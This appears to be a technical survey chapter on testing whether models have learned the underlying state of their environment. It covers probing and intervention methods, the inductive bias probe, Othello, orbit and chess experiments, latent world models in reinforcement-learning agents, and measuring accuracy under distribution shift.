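1. **Decode the feature.** Train a probe on inputs where the feature does not go together with other features, or the probe may read one of those instead. Train the same probe on a control task and on an untrained copy of the network. In the 32-input task, a probe could read the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy, so success there would have revealed nothing about learning. Don't discard a feature because it explains little variance.
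2. **Intervene on it.** Push the activity along the direction that separates inputs with the feature from inputs without it, or copy in the activity from an input with the opposite value. Try several strengths, starting small. Push equally hard in random directions for comparison. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing components that both the probe and the model relied on changed the model's output much more than removing the same number that only the probe relied on.
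3. **Check that behaviour changes.** The answers that should depend on the feature should change, and the others should not. Include unfamiliar and difficult inputs, because a simplified account of a model can predict its answers on ordinary data and fail on harder cases.
4. **Repeat across training runs.** Train the network again from different starting weights and repeat the first three steps. Compare the effects of the interventions instead of the networks' similarity scores, since two runs can compute the same hard feature in different ways. If only one trained model is available, the finding applies to that model alone.

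A successful intervention shows that a feature can change the answer, but not that it is the only one that does. A strong push on one feature can overwhelm the contribution of another. Evaluators also tend to test the features that PCA or regression has already revealed, which are likely to be the easy ones. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend describing the model's behaviour as completely as possible and looking for parts that the known features do not explain. In the 32-input task, an evaluator who had found only the easy feature would notice that changing it never affected the second output.

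## Testing whether a sequence model has learned the underlying state

A sequence model predicts the next item, or token, such as the next move in a game or the next position of a planet. A model whose activity encodes every disc on an Othello board may still respond differently to two move orders that lead to the same board. Researchers can test for this from behaviour alone if they know the true states.

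### Why accurate next-step prediction is not enough

Suppose a walker starts at position 1, the left end of a line of five positions. At each step it moves left, moves right or stays put, and it can't step off either end. A model receives only the moves so far and predicts the next one. The state is the walker's position. At positions 2 and 3 all three moves are legal, so testing the next move can't show whether the model distinguishes these positions. That requires testing at least two moves ahead, because the walker can move left twice from position 3 but not from position 2.

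In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) study environments with finitely many states and fixed rules. They prove that if a model allows exactly the right next moves after every legal sequence, it also allows exactly the right whole sequences. However, getting the next moves almost exactly right guarantees very little.

"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" uses the example of a Connect 4 variant with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. Players drop discs into any column that isn't full until the grid is full. A model that ignores the board and names a column at random gives a legal move in more than 99% of states. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, for any two distinct states, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. In this game the shortest such sequence can be hundreds of moves long,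 so a test of single moves almost never tells the two states apart.

A trained model can predict valid next steps without having accurately learned the underlying state. Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly 100% of the turns the models predicted were possible, and the models usually found the shortest route between two places. But the street maps the researchers reconstructed from these routes contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. When the researchers forced detours, the models' route planning failed.

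### The inductive bias probe

In their 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues test how a model learns new tasks instead of how well it does the old one. If it has organised its inputs by state, it should extrapolate by state when it learns something new. They call the test an inductive bias probe, but unlike the probes in the previous section it does not read the model's activity. For an environment with finitely many states, it works as follows:

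1. Invent a task by giving each state a random label, 0 or 1. All inputs that lead to the same state get the same label.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the task, which means training it further on a small set of labelled inputs. Vafa and colleagues used 100.
3. Record the fine-tuned model's predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat with new random labels, each time starting from the original model. Vafa and colleagues used 100 tasks.
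5. Compare the predictions for pairs of inputs across all the tasks.

The last step measures agreement instead of accuracy because a small data set may leave out some states, and the true rules allow either label for those states.

Let m(x) be the fine-tuned model's prediction for input x, and φ(x) the state that x leads to. The score for respecting state is the probability that two inputs with the same state get the same prediction:

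R = P( m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) ).

The score for distinguishing state is the probability that two inputs with different states get different predictions:

D = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ).

For example, suppose inputs a₁ and a₂ lead to state A, and b₁ and b₂ lead to state B. A faulty model learns every task correctly, except that it treats b₂ as if it led to A. It always makes the same prediction for a₁ and a₂, but it makes the same prediction for b₁ and b₂ only when A and B have the same label, which is half the time. So R = (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. Four pairs lead to different states. The two that include b₁ get different predictions half the time, and the two that include b₂ never do, so D = (0.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.25.

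Even a perfect model would only have D = 0.5, because random labels for two states agree half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is what an uninformative model would get. In this example we can do that by doubling D, and by subtracting 0.5 from R (the agreement between random guesses) and then doubling it:

| Model | R | D | R, rescaled | D, rescaled |
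|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the states perfectly | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Treats b₂ as state A | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gives every input the same answer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Guesses separately for each input | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

An evaluator needs both scores because, as the bottom two rows show, a model can get a perfect score for respecting state by treating all states as the same, or for distinguishing state by guessing.

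### Orbits without a law of gravity

The state of a solar system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies. These quantities are continuous, so two orbits almost never have exactly the same state. Vafa and colleagues therefore checked whether the model made similar predictions for orbits with similar states. They compared the model with an oracle, a simple predictor that receives the true state.

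The model was the orbit forecaster described earlier, a transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens from 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. At 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the squared error from assuming the planet stays where it is. Yet when the researchers fine-tuned it on 100 simple functions of the state, it often made similar predictions for orbits with very different states, and different predictions for orbits with similar states.

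They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the gravitational force, which follows Newton's law:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so positions alone can't determine how strong the force is. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two labelled points from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. Since the masses stay fixed along an orbit, the model then only had to work out how the force changes with distance.

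The researchers then used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to summarise the model's predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five did not contain the distance. The same method recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in every sample, so a predictor that used the true state could have passed.

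The results are good evidence that the model did not apply Newton's law. They are weak evidence that it applied five other laws, because a flexible search fitted to inaccurate predictions will tend to produce odd formulas that change with the sample.

Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller version of the test with three large language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model received a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the other times. Most of the results were poor. The prompt did not label the numbers as forces, so the models may have known the law of gravity but failed to recognise that it applied.

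### Othello and the walk along a line

Vafa and colleagues tested models on two tasks with finitely many states: Othello and the walk along a line, which they call the lattice task. They compared transformers with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a summary forward. After the models were trained to predict the next move, every model's top prediction was legal at least 99% of the time in Othello and 100% on the five-position line.

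In Othello, two random games that reach the same board nearly always contain the same moves in a different order. A model could therefore appear to track the board state by using only which moves the players had made. To prevent this, the researchers built their test inputs from 210 openings that all contain the same ten moves.

The table gives the rescaled scores for some of the models. LSTM is an older recurrent design, and Mamba-2 is a newer relative. The "untrained" transformer started the probe's small tasks with random weights, without first learning to predict moves.

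| Model | Line: respects state | Line: distinguishes state | Othello: respects state | Othello: distinguishes state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.617 | 0.864 | 0.653 | 0.694 |
| Transformer | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Transformer, untrained | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |

On the line, all the models scored well with two positions, and their scores fell as the number of positions grew. In Othello, training the transformer to predict moves did not make it better at respecting state, and made it more likely to treat different boards as the same.

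A model that scores low on the probe may still have learned useful information about the state. When the researchers trained the transformers to judge which colour had more discs, the one that had first learned to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the one that started untrained. The probe scores did have some practical value, since models that scored higher also tended to be more accurate on three tasks about the board, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.96.

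The scores also depend on how much fine-tuning data the evaluator uses. With 10 labelled examples per task, the transformer scored 0.862 for respecting state in Othello and 0.363 for distinguishing it. With 500 examples, it scored 0.578 and 0.853. Comparisons between models are fair only if the settings are the same, and no single pair of scores can serve as a pass mark.

### Grouping states by their legal next moves

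Vafa and colleagues suspected that the models were grouping states according to which moves were legal next. On the five-position line, this would put positions 2, 3 and 4 together.

To check this, the researchers split the score for distinguishing states into two, one for pairs of states with the same legal moves and one for pairs with different legal moves. On Othello, the transformer scored 0.458 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.625 for the others. All five kinds of network scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves in both tasks. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models to output the whole board. The Mamba models often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on the predicted board frequently matched those on the real one. Like a value-equivalent model, these models mainly kept the distinctions that their training objective used.

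The models did not lose the other distinctions completely. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) explains why. When a square can't affect the next move, predicting that move doesn't directly train the model to represent the square, but training can encourage this indirectly in two ways. A transformer can reuse activity from earlier moves in later predictions, so training may favour working out a square's contents early. It also applies the same weights at every move, so the computation it learns for positions where a square matters will also run in positions where the square doesn't.

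Rofin and colleagues retrained an Othello model and measured how much each signal contributed to its representation of the board. For squares that affected the next move, the 95% confidence interval for the direct signal's contribution was 2.85 to 12.38 on their scale. For the other squares it was −4.69 to 2.74, which is consistent with no effect. Both indirect signals contributed positively for those squares, so the model still learned them, but less reliably.

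The choice of training games also matters. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) tested OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. The total probability it gave to illegal moves stayed low throughout the game, reaching 7.1% near the end, and simple probes on its activity could separate legal moves from illegal ones. They contrast this result with the 2024 findings of Vafa and colleagues, whose model was trained on championship games. That model could predict a move after one sequence of moves but reject it after another sequence that led to the same board. Strong players avoid many legal moves, so their games provide less evidence about which moves the rules allow.

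### Kepler or Newton

The orbit result could mean that transformers are bad at finding physical laws, or that something in the set-up prevented this one from finding them. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the set-up was the problem, and they change three parts of it.

Liu and colleagues first look at how the model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. Each token's representation starts as a random list of numbers, so the representations of neighbouring bins are initially no more alike than those of distant ones, and the model has to learn the layout of space from data. Liu and colleagues tried to recover the coordinates from the trained model's token representations with a linear formula. The fit had an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurry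 clusters.

In a simpler test with points moving back and forth along a line, the error in this map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

The damaged map can't be the whole explanation, because the model predicted positions almost perfectly and so must have had accurate information about them in some form. Liu and colleagues concede that the model could have stored the map in a way that a linear formula wouldn't recover.

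Liu and colleagues' second change was to give the model the coordinates as continuous numbers. Vafa and colleagues had found that this made its predictions worse. Liu and colleagues trace the problem to small errors that build up as the model feeds its own predictions back in, which can send the predicted planet into the sun. They added random noise to the past positions during training so that the model learned to predict from imperfect inputs. With the best amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave more accurate orbits than bins at every training set size they tried.

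Newton's law still did not appear in the model. When the model could use the last 100 positions, probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly, but recovered the force less well. The model seemed to fit an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continue the curve. Liu and colleagues call this a Keplerian model, after Kepler, who found that planets move in ellipses.

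The third change was to limit the model to the last two positions, which are too few to determine an ellipse by their shape alone. But if the time step Δt is short, the next position is approximately

r_{t+1} ≈ 2r_t − r_{t−1} + (Δt)² a_t,

where a_t is the acceleration that gravity causes at position r_t. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. A model that has only two positions therefore needs something equivalent to the force.

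| | Last 100 positions | Last 2 positions |
|---|---|---|
| R² of probes for the ellipse | About 0.998 | About 0.9 |
| R² of probes for the force | About 0.9 | About 0.999 |
| Error in predicted positions | Lower | Higher |

This changes the likely explanation for the original failure. A transformer can learn an accurate representation of force, and whether it does depends on choices about its inputs that are unrelated to its size or the amount of data.

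Accurate prediction does not show that a model has learned the underlying state. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the model that represented force better made worse predictions, because the other model fit an ellipse to many points, which is less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose between the two by predictive accuracy would pick the ellipse-fitting model. Liu and colleagues describe prediction as "necessary but not sufficient" for a world model.

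The two-position remedy also depends on a simplification in Liu and colleagues' data, where every planet orbits a sun of the same mass, so two positions determine the next one. In the original data, the sun's mass varied tenfold. Two positions give a planet's location and velocity but not the strength of the sun's pull, so the model would need at least a third. The person choosing the context length also had to know in advance that Newton's law involves only the recent past. The evidence for a force-based model comes from linear probes, which do not show that the model would extrapolate by Newton's law after fine-tuning, as the inductive bias probe requires.

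### Predicting a state without seeing the one before it

Some prediction tasks teach more about the state than others, even with the same data. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) built artificial worlds of 1,024 states in which actions obey a general rule. In one world, moving right always undoes moving left. A model that has learned this rule and has seen that moving left leads from state 2 to state 1 can infer that moving right leads from 1 to 2. Detkov and Thomson left out 10% of one action's transitions, all of which could be inferred from the rest in this way.

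In one experiment, models were trained on paths of two actions. In ordinary next-state training, the model was given the starting state and the first action and predicted the middle state. It was then given the true middle state and the second action and predicted the final state. It learned every transition in the training data but got less than 1% of the transitions missing from that data right. In the other version, the model predicted the same states without ever being given the middle one, and it got an average of 96% of the missing transitions right across three kinds of rule.

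Their explanation is that next-state training lets a model learn each transition separately. After a move left from state 2, the model's activity only has to produce the answer "1". It need not resemble the activity the model computes when given state 1 as input. If the model has to predict the result of two actions without seeing the state between them, it must use the result of the first action as the starting point for the second. This encourages it to represent a state the same way however that state was reached.

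Hiding the middle state failed for rules in which repeating one action several times leads back to the start. Accuracy also fell from 95% to 49% when a missing transition depended on another missing transition. The result is more relevant to the orbit model, which receives each true position before predicting the next, than to the Othello models, which are never given a board.

### Moves chosen to cause mistakes

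An evaluator who can't fine-tune a model can still search for sequences that make it break the rules. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, did this with 24 chess models. Their strongest attacker plays white against the model. At each turn it plays the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply.

The attacker could force illegal moves from every model, even though those trained on the largest data sets made legal moves 99.75–99.98% of the time in ordinary tests. One of the most robust models was trained to predict the next move in 16 million human games. The attacker forced it into an illegal move in just under 40% of games that began with openings from its training data, and in 86% of games that began with 60 random legal moves. Much of its apparent grasp of the rules therefore depended on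 staying in familiar kinds of position.

One illegal reply proves that a model does not follow the rules in every position, but it does not show that the model lacks a representation of the board. A model could represent the board correctly and still choose its move without relying on that representation entirely. A failed attack proves even less, because a better attacker might succeed. In this study, an attacker that played the moves to which the model assigned the lowest probability was about as effective as one that moved at random, so an evaluator who had used only that attacker would have overestimated how well several models follow the rules.

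### One rule for every length, or a rule for each

A model that tracks the state can use the same update after the fifth move as after the fiftieth. Teoh, Tomar and Ahn (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point out that transformers have no inherent incentive to compress the past into a compact state, because they can look back at the whole sequence each time they make a prediction. A recurrent network has to compress the past, since its summary is all it carries forward.

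Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured the difference on simple tasks, such as adding a list of numbers and giving the remainder after division by 5. The state is the running remainder, and the update is the same at every step. They first found how many examples a model needs to learn each sequence length separately, then how many it needs to learn all the lengths together. The ratio is the sharing factor:

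κ = (sum of the examples needed for each length separately) / (examples needed for all lengths together).

If a model learns one update and reuses it, training on examples of one length also helps it with other lengths, so κ is well above 1. If it learns a separate solution for each length, κ is about 1.

For transformers, the sharing factor κ was about 1 or lower in every version of the task. It was lowest, at 0.28, when the models wrote out the running remainders after reading the whole list, although transformers otherwise learned most efficiently in this format. In that case, one transformer needed about 3.6 times as many examples to learn all the lengths together as separate transformers needed in total. For recurrent networks, κ was well above 1 in the formats that suited them.

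Models with a high sharing factor were also the ones that handled sequences longer than any in their training data. These were small networks trained from scratch on artificial tasks, so the figures may not apply to large language models. But a transformer's accuracy at its training lengths is poor evidence of its accuracy at other lengths, so evaluators should report accuracy separately for each length, including some beyond the training range.

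## Testing the environment model inside an agent trained on reward

The orbit and Othello models only make predictions. Agents also act, and many contain a network that predicts the results of their actions. An evaluator can test that network directly. In such an agent, an encoder turns recent observations into a list of numbers, z, called the latent state. A dynamics network, f̂, takes z and a possible action and predicts the next z. The agent uses these predictions to compare plans or practise. The encoder and f̂ together make up a latent world model.

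Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three agents of this kind, which differ in what shapes z:

- Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe DreamerV3. It learns to reconstruct its observations from the latent state and to predict rewards. It trains a policy on imagined sequences of up to 16 steps, then acts on that policy without looking ahead.
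- Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, leave out reconstruction because predicting raw observations far ahead is hard and doesn't necessarily lead to good control. TD-MPC2 learns to predict the next latent state, the reward and the value. It plans a few steps ahead and relies on its value estimate for everything after that.
- Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, use no rewards in training. Their agent, LeWM, learns only to predict the next latent state. A second term in the loss spreads the latent states out, because otherwise the encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every observation the same z. A separate planner then searches for actions that lead to a chosen goal.

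### What a faithful model has to do

A latent world model is faithful if f̂ predicts the encoding of the state that the environment reaches and different states have different latent states. Under this definition, the model may receive a few observations before the test begins.

This is a strict standard, because the model has to keep facts that never affect the agent's reward. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses a broader definition, under which a world model only has to capture the aspects of an environment that are useful for its purpose. A value-equivalent model can meet that definition. Faithfulness matters more to someone who wants to reuse the model for a new task or check an agent's plans by running them through it.

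To measure how well f̂ predicts the encodings of real observations, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider propose latent rollout consistency (LRC):

1. Record episodes of observations and actions.
2. Encode the start of each episode, then apply f̂ once for each recorded action, without any further observations. After H steps this gives a prediction, ẑ_H.
3. Encode the real observations up to step H, which gives z_H.
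4. Compare the two across episodes:

LRC(H) = R²(z_H, ẑ_H).

The score is the average R² across the numbers in the latent state, with more weight given to numbers that vary more. A score of 100% means perfect prediction, and 0% is no better than always predicting each number's average.

### How an agent can succeed with a bad model

Suppose a cart has to reach position 0 on a line and can move one place left, move one place right or stay put. Its encoder is perfect, so z is the position. The true rule is x′ = x + a, where a is −1, 0 or +1, but the agent has learned

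ẑ′ = 1.2z + a.

From position 4, the agent predicts 3.8 if it moves left, 4.8 if it stays and 5.8 if it moves right. It therefore moves left, observes its real position, 3, and plans again. It makes the right choice at every position and reaches 0 in four moves, the fewest possible.

For the LRC, the model has to predict the whole trip from the first observation. The table uses this episode and its mirror image, which starts at −4:

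| Steps | True position | Predicted position | LRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.80 | 93% |
| 2 | 2 | 3.56 | 39% |
| 3 | 1 | 3.27 | −416% |

The agent earns the maximum reward, even though its model's predictions are far worse than a guess of the average by the third step. When acting, the agent observes the environment again after every move, which stops the errors from building up. A probe would not reveal the problem either, because the latent state contains the exact position.

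Low consistency can also come from the encoder. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider took a planner that used the true simulator and added noise to one part at a time. Noise in the dynamics lowered reward and LRC together, while probes still decoded the state perfectly. Noise in the encoder made LRC collapse, but reward could stay high. A low LRC score therefore doesn't show which part is faulty or that planning will fail.

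### High rewards and poor predictions

The main study used three simple simulated tasks. In Pendulum, the agent swings a pole upright and balances it. In CartPole it does the same by moving a cart, and in Reacher it brings the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target. The researchers trained each agent on each task from the true state (positions and velocities) and, separately, from pixels, with four training runs per combination. For each task they recorded 1,000 test episodes of 100 steps, using random actions to cover a wide range of states. They measured reward separately, with each agent choosing its own actions.

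DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards from pixels even though their predictions went wrong within a few steps. On CartPole, TD-MPC2's LRC after ten steps was 97.4% from true states but only 29.6% from pixels. DreamerV3's was 95.2% from true states and 63.8% from pixels.

A good short-range score doesn't guarantee success either. From pixels, LeWM had a ten-step LRC of 96.7% on CartPole but a reward of only 151, compared with 757 from true states. Swinging the pole up takes longer than the 30 steps over which the researchers measured consistency, and LeWM has no value estimate to account for the later steps.

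Testing on random actions might seem unfair to agents that never act randomly, so the researchers repeated the test on episodes that each agent had produced itself. LRC was the same or lower in every case except pixel-based LeWM on Reacher, and some agents with poor predictions still earned high rewards. The metric may account for part of any drop, because a skilled agent's episodes can be more alike, and the same error then gives a lower R².

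The pattern also appeared in a much larger model, a 317-million-parameter version of TD-MPC2 that Hansen and colleagues had trained on 30 tasks. Across those tasks, the rank correlation between reward and LRC at 30 steps was −0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero. On most tasks with a walking robot, the model earned nearly the maximum reward with an LRC close to zero. The model received true states rather than pixels, so pixel input can't be the only cause of poor prediction. Consistency tended to be lower for bodies with more state variables.

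### The trouble with velocity

A single image shows the positions of objects but not their velocities. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained probes to decode both from the agent's latent states, and compared the errors with those of a control probe trained on shuffled answers. Position errors were mostly 0–7% of the control's, whether the agent had learned from states or pixels. Velocity errors were 3–22% of the control's, and were much higher for agents trained from pixels than for those trained from states.

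To test whether this explained the poor predictions, the researchers trained new CartPole agents that received the true velocities along with the pictures. During the LRC test, these agents received the velocities only at the start and had to predict the rest. TD-MPC2's LRC after ten steps rose from 29.6% to 80.8%. DreamerV3's fell from 63.8% to 37.9%, possibly because the velocities reached the part of the model that processes observations but not the part that predicts without observations.

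Better predictions still didn't reliably bring better rewards. The table compares agents that received the true state with agents that received one picture and the true velocities:

| Agent on CartPole | LRC, 10 steps | LRC, 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, true state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2, picture and velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM, true state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
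| LeWM, picture and velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

The two versions of TD-MPC2 earn almost equal rewards, but by 30 steps one predicts well and the other hardly predicts at all.

A model can also fail to learn the dynamics because of the form of its input, even when that input contains all the information it needs. Another experiment passed the true CartPole state through a reversible scrambling function. LeWM solved the task with no scrambling or one layer of it, but failed with two or three, and its LRC also declined.

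### Removing the parts trained on reward

If TD-MPC2's environment model is poor, something else must be producing its good decisions. To test this, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the reward, value and policy parts and planned with only the frozen dynamics model. A probe translated each predicted latent state into positions and velocities, and the planner chose the actions that brought these closest to the goal.

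The version trained on true states still scored about 900 on Pendulum and CartPole, out of a maximum of about 1,000, but it had to plan at least 20–50 steps ahead, whereas the complete agent plans only three. The version trained on pixels scored only about 550 on Pendulum and 400 on CartPole. On Reacher, both versions did well with a single step of planning.

The state-based version recovered its full performance, so removing the parts cannot by itself explain the drop. The pixel-based agent must have relied on those parts to make up for its inaccurate dynamics. The size of the drop is less certain, because the probe may have misread some of the predicted states and there were only three training runs per condition.

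A different test on Atari games points the same way. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, froze the environment models of five trained agents. They then trained a new policy from scratch inside each model and tried it in the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21:

| Agent | Original policy | New policy trained inside the frozen model |
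|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

When an outside player controlled the paddle inside these models, balls vanished or reversed direction for no reason. The games had looked consistent under the agents' original policies, so an evaluator who tried only those could have missed the faults. The researchers tested four of the agents more widely, on 26 Atari games, and for each agent the new policies did worse in at least 22. They trained each original agent only once, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

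Lu and colleagues suggest that an environment model can help an agent learn without being a reliable simulator. It only has to supply extra practice close to what the agent is currently doing, while new experience keeps correcting it. They tested this by freezing the model partway through training while the policy continued to learn. The explanation fit some agents better than others: DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER showed a weaker effect, Simulus did not get worse, and STORM showed no consistent pattern.

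Narrow training data may contribute too, as it did for the world models trained on expert behaviour. *Neural Motion Simulator* (2025) reports that environment models trained on random actions generally predicted better than those trained on an agent's own stored experience.

### How far to trust the consistency score

LRC compares latent states within each model's own latent space, which has 1,536 dimensions in DreamerV3, 512 in TD-MPC2 and 192 in LeWM. Dimensions that vary more also have more influence on the score. Easy features often account for most of the variance in a network's activity, so a model could score well while badly predicting a feature that varies little but matters a lot.

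Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider checked the score by decoding the predicted latent states into physical quantities and comparing those with the true values. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.81, and the main conclusions held under both. Most pixel-based models looked better on the physical measure, though, so their LRC may overstate their errors. But the probes used for decoding were trained on encodings of real observations, so they may decode predicted states incorrectly.

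The three main environments are small and have no randomness, and each condition has only four training runs. The researchers present their results as counterexamples to the assumption that successful control implies an accurate model, and do not claim that all latent world models fail in these ways.

### Why the theorems can still be right

These results seem to conflict with the theorems on general agents and with P-learning, which recovered accurate environment models from agents' choices and Q-values. But the two lines of work looked for the model in different places, in agents with different goals and observations:

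| Work | Where the researchers looked for the model | Goals | What the agent observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues, theorem | Choices between long tasks | All sequences up to a given length | Full state |
| Letcher and colleagues, Reacher | Q-values | Four positions for one arm | Full state |
| Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, main study | Dynamics network | One task per agent | Full state or pixels |
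| Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, large TD-MPC2 | Dynamics network | 30 tasks across 11 bodies | Full state |

The most important difference is which part of the agent each study examined. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment, but not that any particular network inside the agent predicts it well. An agent could have an inaccurate f̂ and a value network that reflects the environment accurately, a possibility that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also raise. Their experiment on TD-MPC2 shows that the parts trained on reward compensate for an inaccurate dynamics model, but not that those parts contain an accurate environment model.

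The number of goals matters because one goal often leaves the next state undetermined. An agent that only swings up a pole falls far short of the competence that the theorem assumes. The 30-task model may not be a much better match, because its tasks are spread across 11 bodies, an average of fewer than three per body. Its encoder and dynamics network also receive a task label, so they can treat the same body differently in different tasks. Pixel-based TD-MPC2 predicted better on Reacher, where the target moves between episodes, than on the other two tasks, so varied goals may help. But the Reacher arm also stays still unless the agent moves it, which makes its motion easier to predict.

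Differences in what the agents observed explain only part of the conflict. The agents in the theorem and in the P-learning experiments received the full state, while the worst predictions in the main study mostly came from models given pixels. But the 30-task model also received the full state, and it still predicted badly on many tasks.

It remains unclear what a capable agent has to learn about facts it can't observe. Letcher and colleagues do not analyze partly observed environments. Cifuentes includes them, but does not work out which transitions an evaluator could recover when the goals refer to observations instead of true states.

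Neither side has tried its test on the other's agents. One could compare the tests directly by training TD-MPC2 on many goals with one body, measuring the LRC of its dynamics network, and extracting a second environment model from its Q-values. If the extracted model were accurate and the dynamics network were not, the agent would contain the right information in a form its planner does not use. If both were inaccurate, P-learning's success on Reacher would probably depend on something specific to that agent or its training.

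## Measuring the effect of a change in the data

An evaluator can know that a classifier relies on scenery without knowing how much accuracy it will lose in a new region. To find out, the evaluator specifies the expected shift, obtains data that show it, separates the causes of any change in accuracy, and estimates accuracy where labels are missing.

The standard names for shifts describe which part of p(x, y) changes, but another division is more useful for choosing test data. In *Rethinking GA²Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) separate diversity shift, where new inputs come from a region that the training data never covered, from correlation shift, where a spurious correlation in the training data weakens or reverses. For the cow and camel classifier, photographs taken in snow are a diversity shift and cows on sand are a correlation shift. A test on snow photographs would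 not measure how well the classifier handles cows on sand.

### Collecting or simulating the new data

The best test data are labelled examples from the place where the model will be used. Without those, an evaluator can withhold an unusual part of the existing data. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, do this with one function that describes each example and another that decides which examples to withhold. They applied this method to about 45,000 recorded driving scenes, in which models predict where road users will go. In one test, they withhold the 15% of scenes with the most background road users (those that don't affect the car's behaviour), then delete those road users from the withheld scenes.

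As a control, they also split the same scenes at random. The error in the predicted final position was on average 0.57% higher in the test scenes than in the validation scenes on the random split, and 21% higher on the shifted split. The control rules out ordinary variation between samples, but crowded scenes may still be harder for reasons unrelated to the deleted road users.

A model whose accuracy drops only slightly may have been inaccurate to begin with. A naive predictor that had no information about the map or other road users got only 12% worse on the shifted scenes, while a model called AutoBot got 27% worse. But the naive predictor's error on those scenes was 12.8 metres, compared with 3.3 metres for AutoBot. An evaluator should report both the drop in accuracy and the accuracy on the shifted data.

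Simulators allow more drastic changes. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 robot policies on eight tasks, with 22 kinds of change made before the robot started and 20 made while it was moving. Success rates fell by 25.1–41.8 percentage points with the changes made beforehand and by 16.7–32.5 points with those made during the task. For one policy, LingBot-VA, the more harmful timing depended on what changed. It succeeded 56.7% of the time when the place where an object belonged was moved beforehand, but 29.2% when it was moved during the task. With camera changes, it succeeded 6.3% of the time when they were made beforehand and 60.8% when they were made during the task.

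Dimitriadis and colleagues used a search algorithm to find connected regions of a data set whose removal from training hurts model performance most. Across 40 data sets, a model built from smooth curves lost less accuracy in the missing regions than LightGBM, a popular method based on decision trees. Removing such regions is useful for comparing models, but it overstates the losses to expect in practice.

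### Separating the causes of a drop

Suppose a wildlife classifier is right on 98% of daytime photographs and 60% of night photographs. If 90% of the photographs come from daytime, its overall accuracy is

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 60% = 94.2%.

At a new site, half the photographs were taken at night. If nothing else changed, accuracy would be 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 60% = 79%. The evaluator labels a sample and measures an accuracy of 70%. Of the 24.2 points lost, 15.2 come from the new mix of day and night photographs, and the other 9 come from changes within the two groups.

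In general, let w be a group's share of the data and a the model's accuracy on it, with a prime for the new values. Then

change in accuracy = Σ (w′ − w) a + Σ w′ (a′ − a),

summed over the groups. The first sum is the effect of the mix and the second is the effect of changes within groups.

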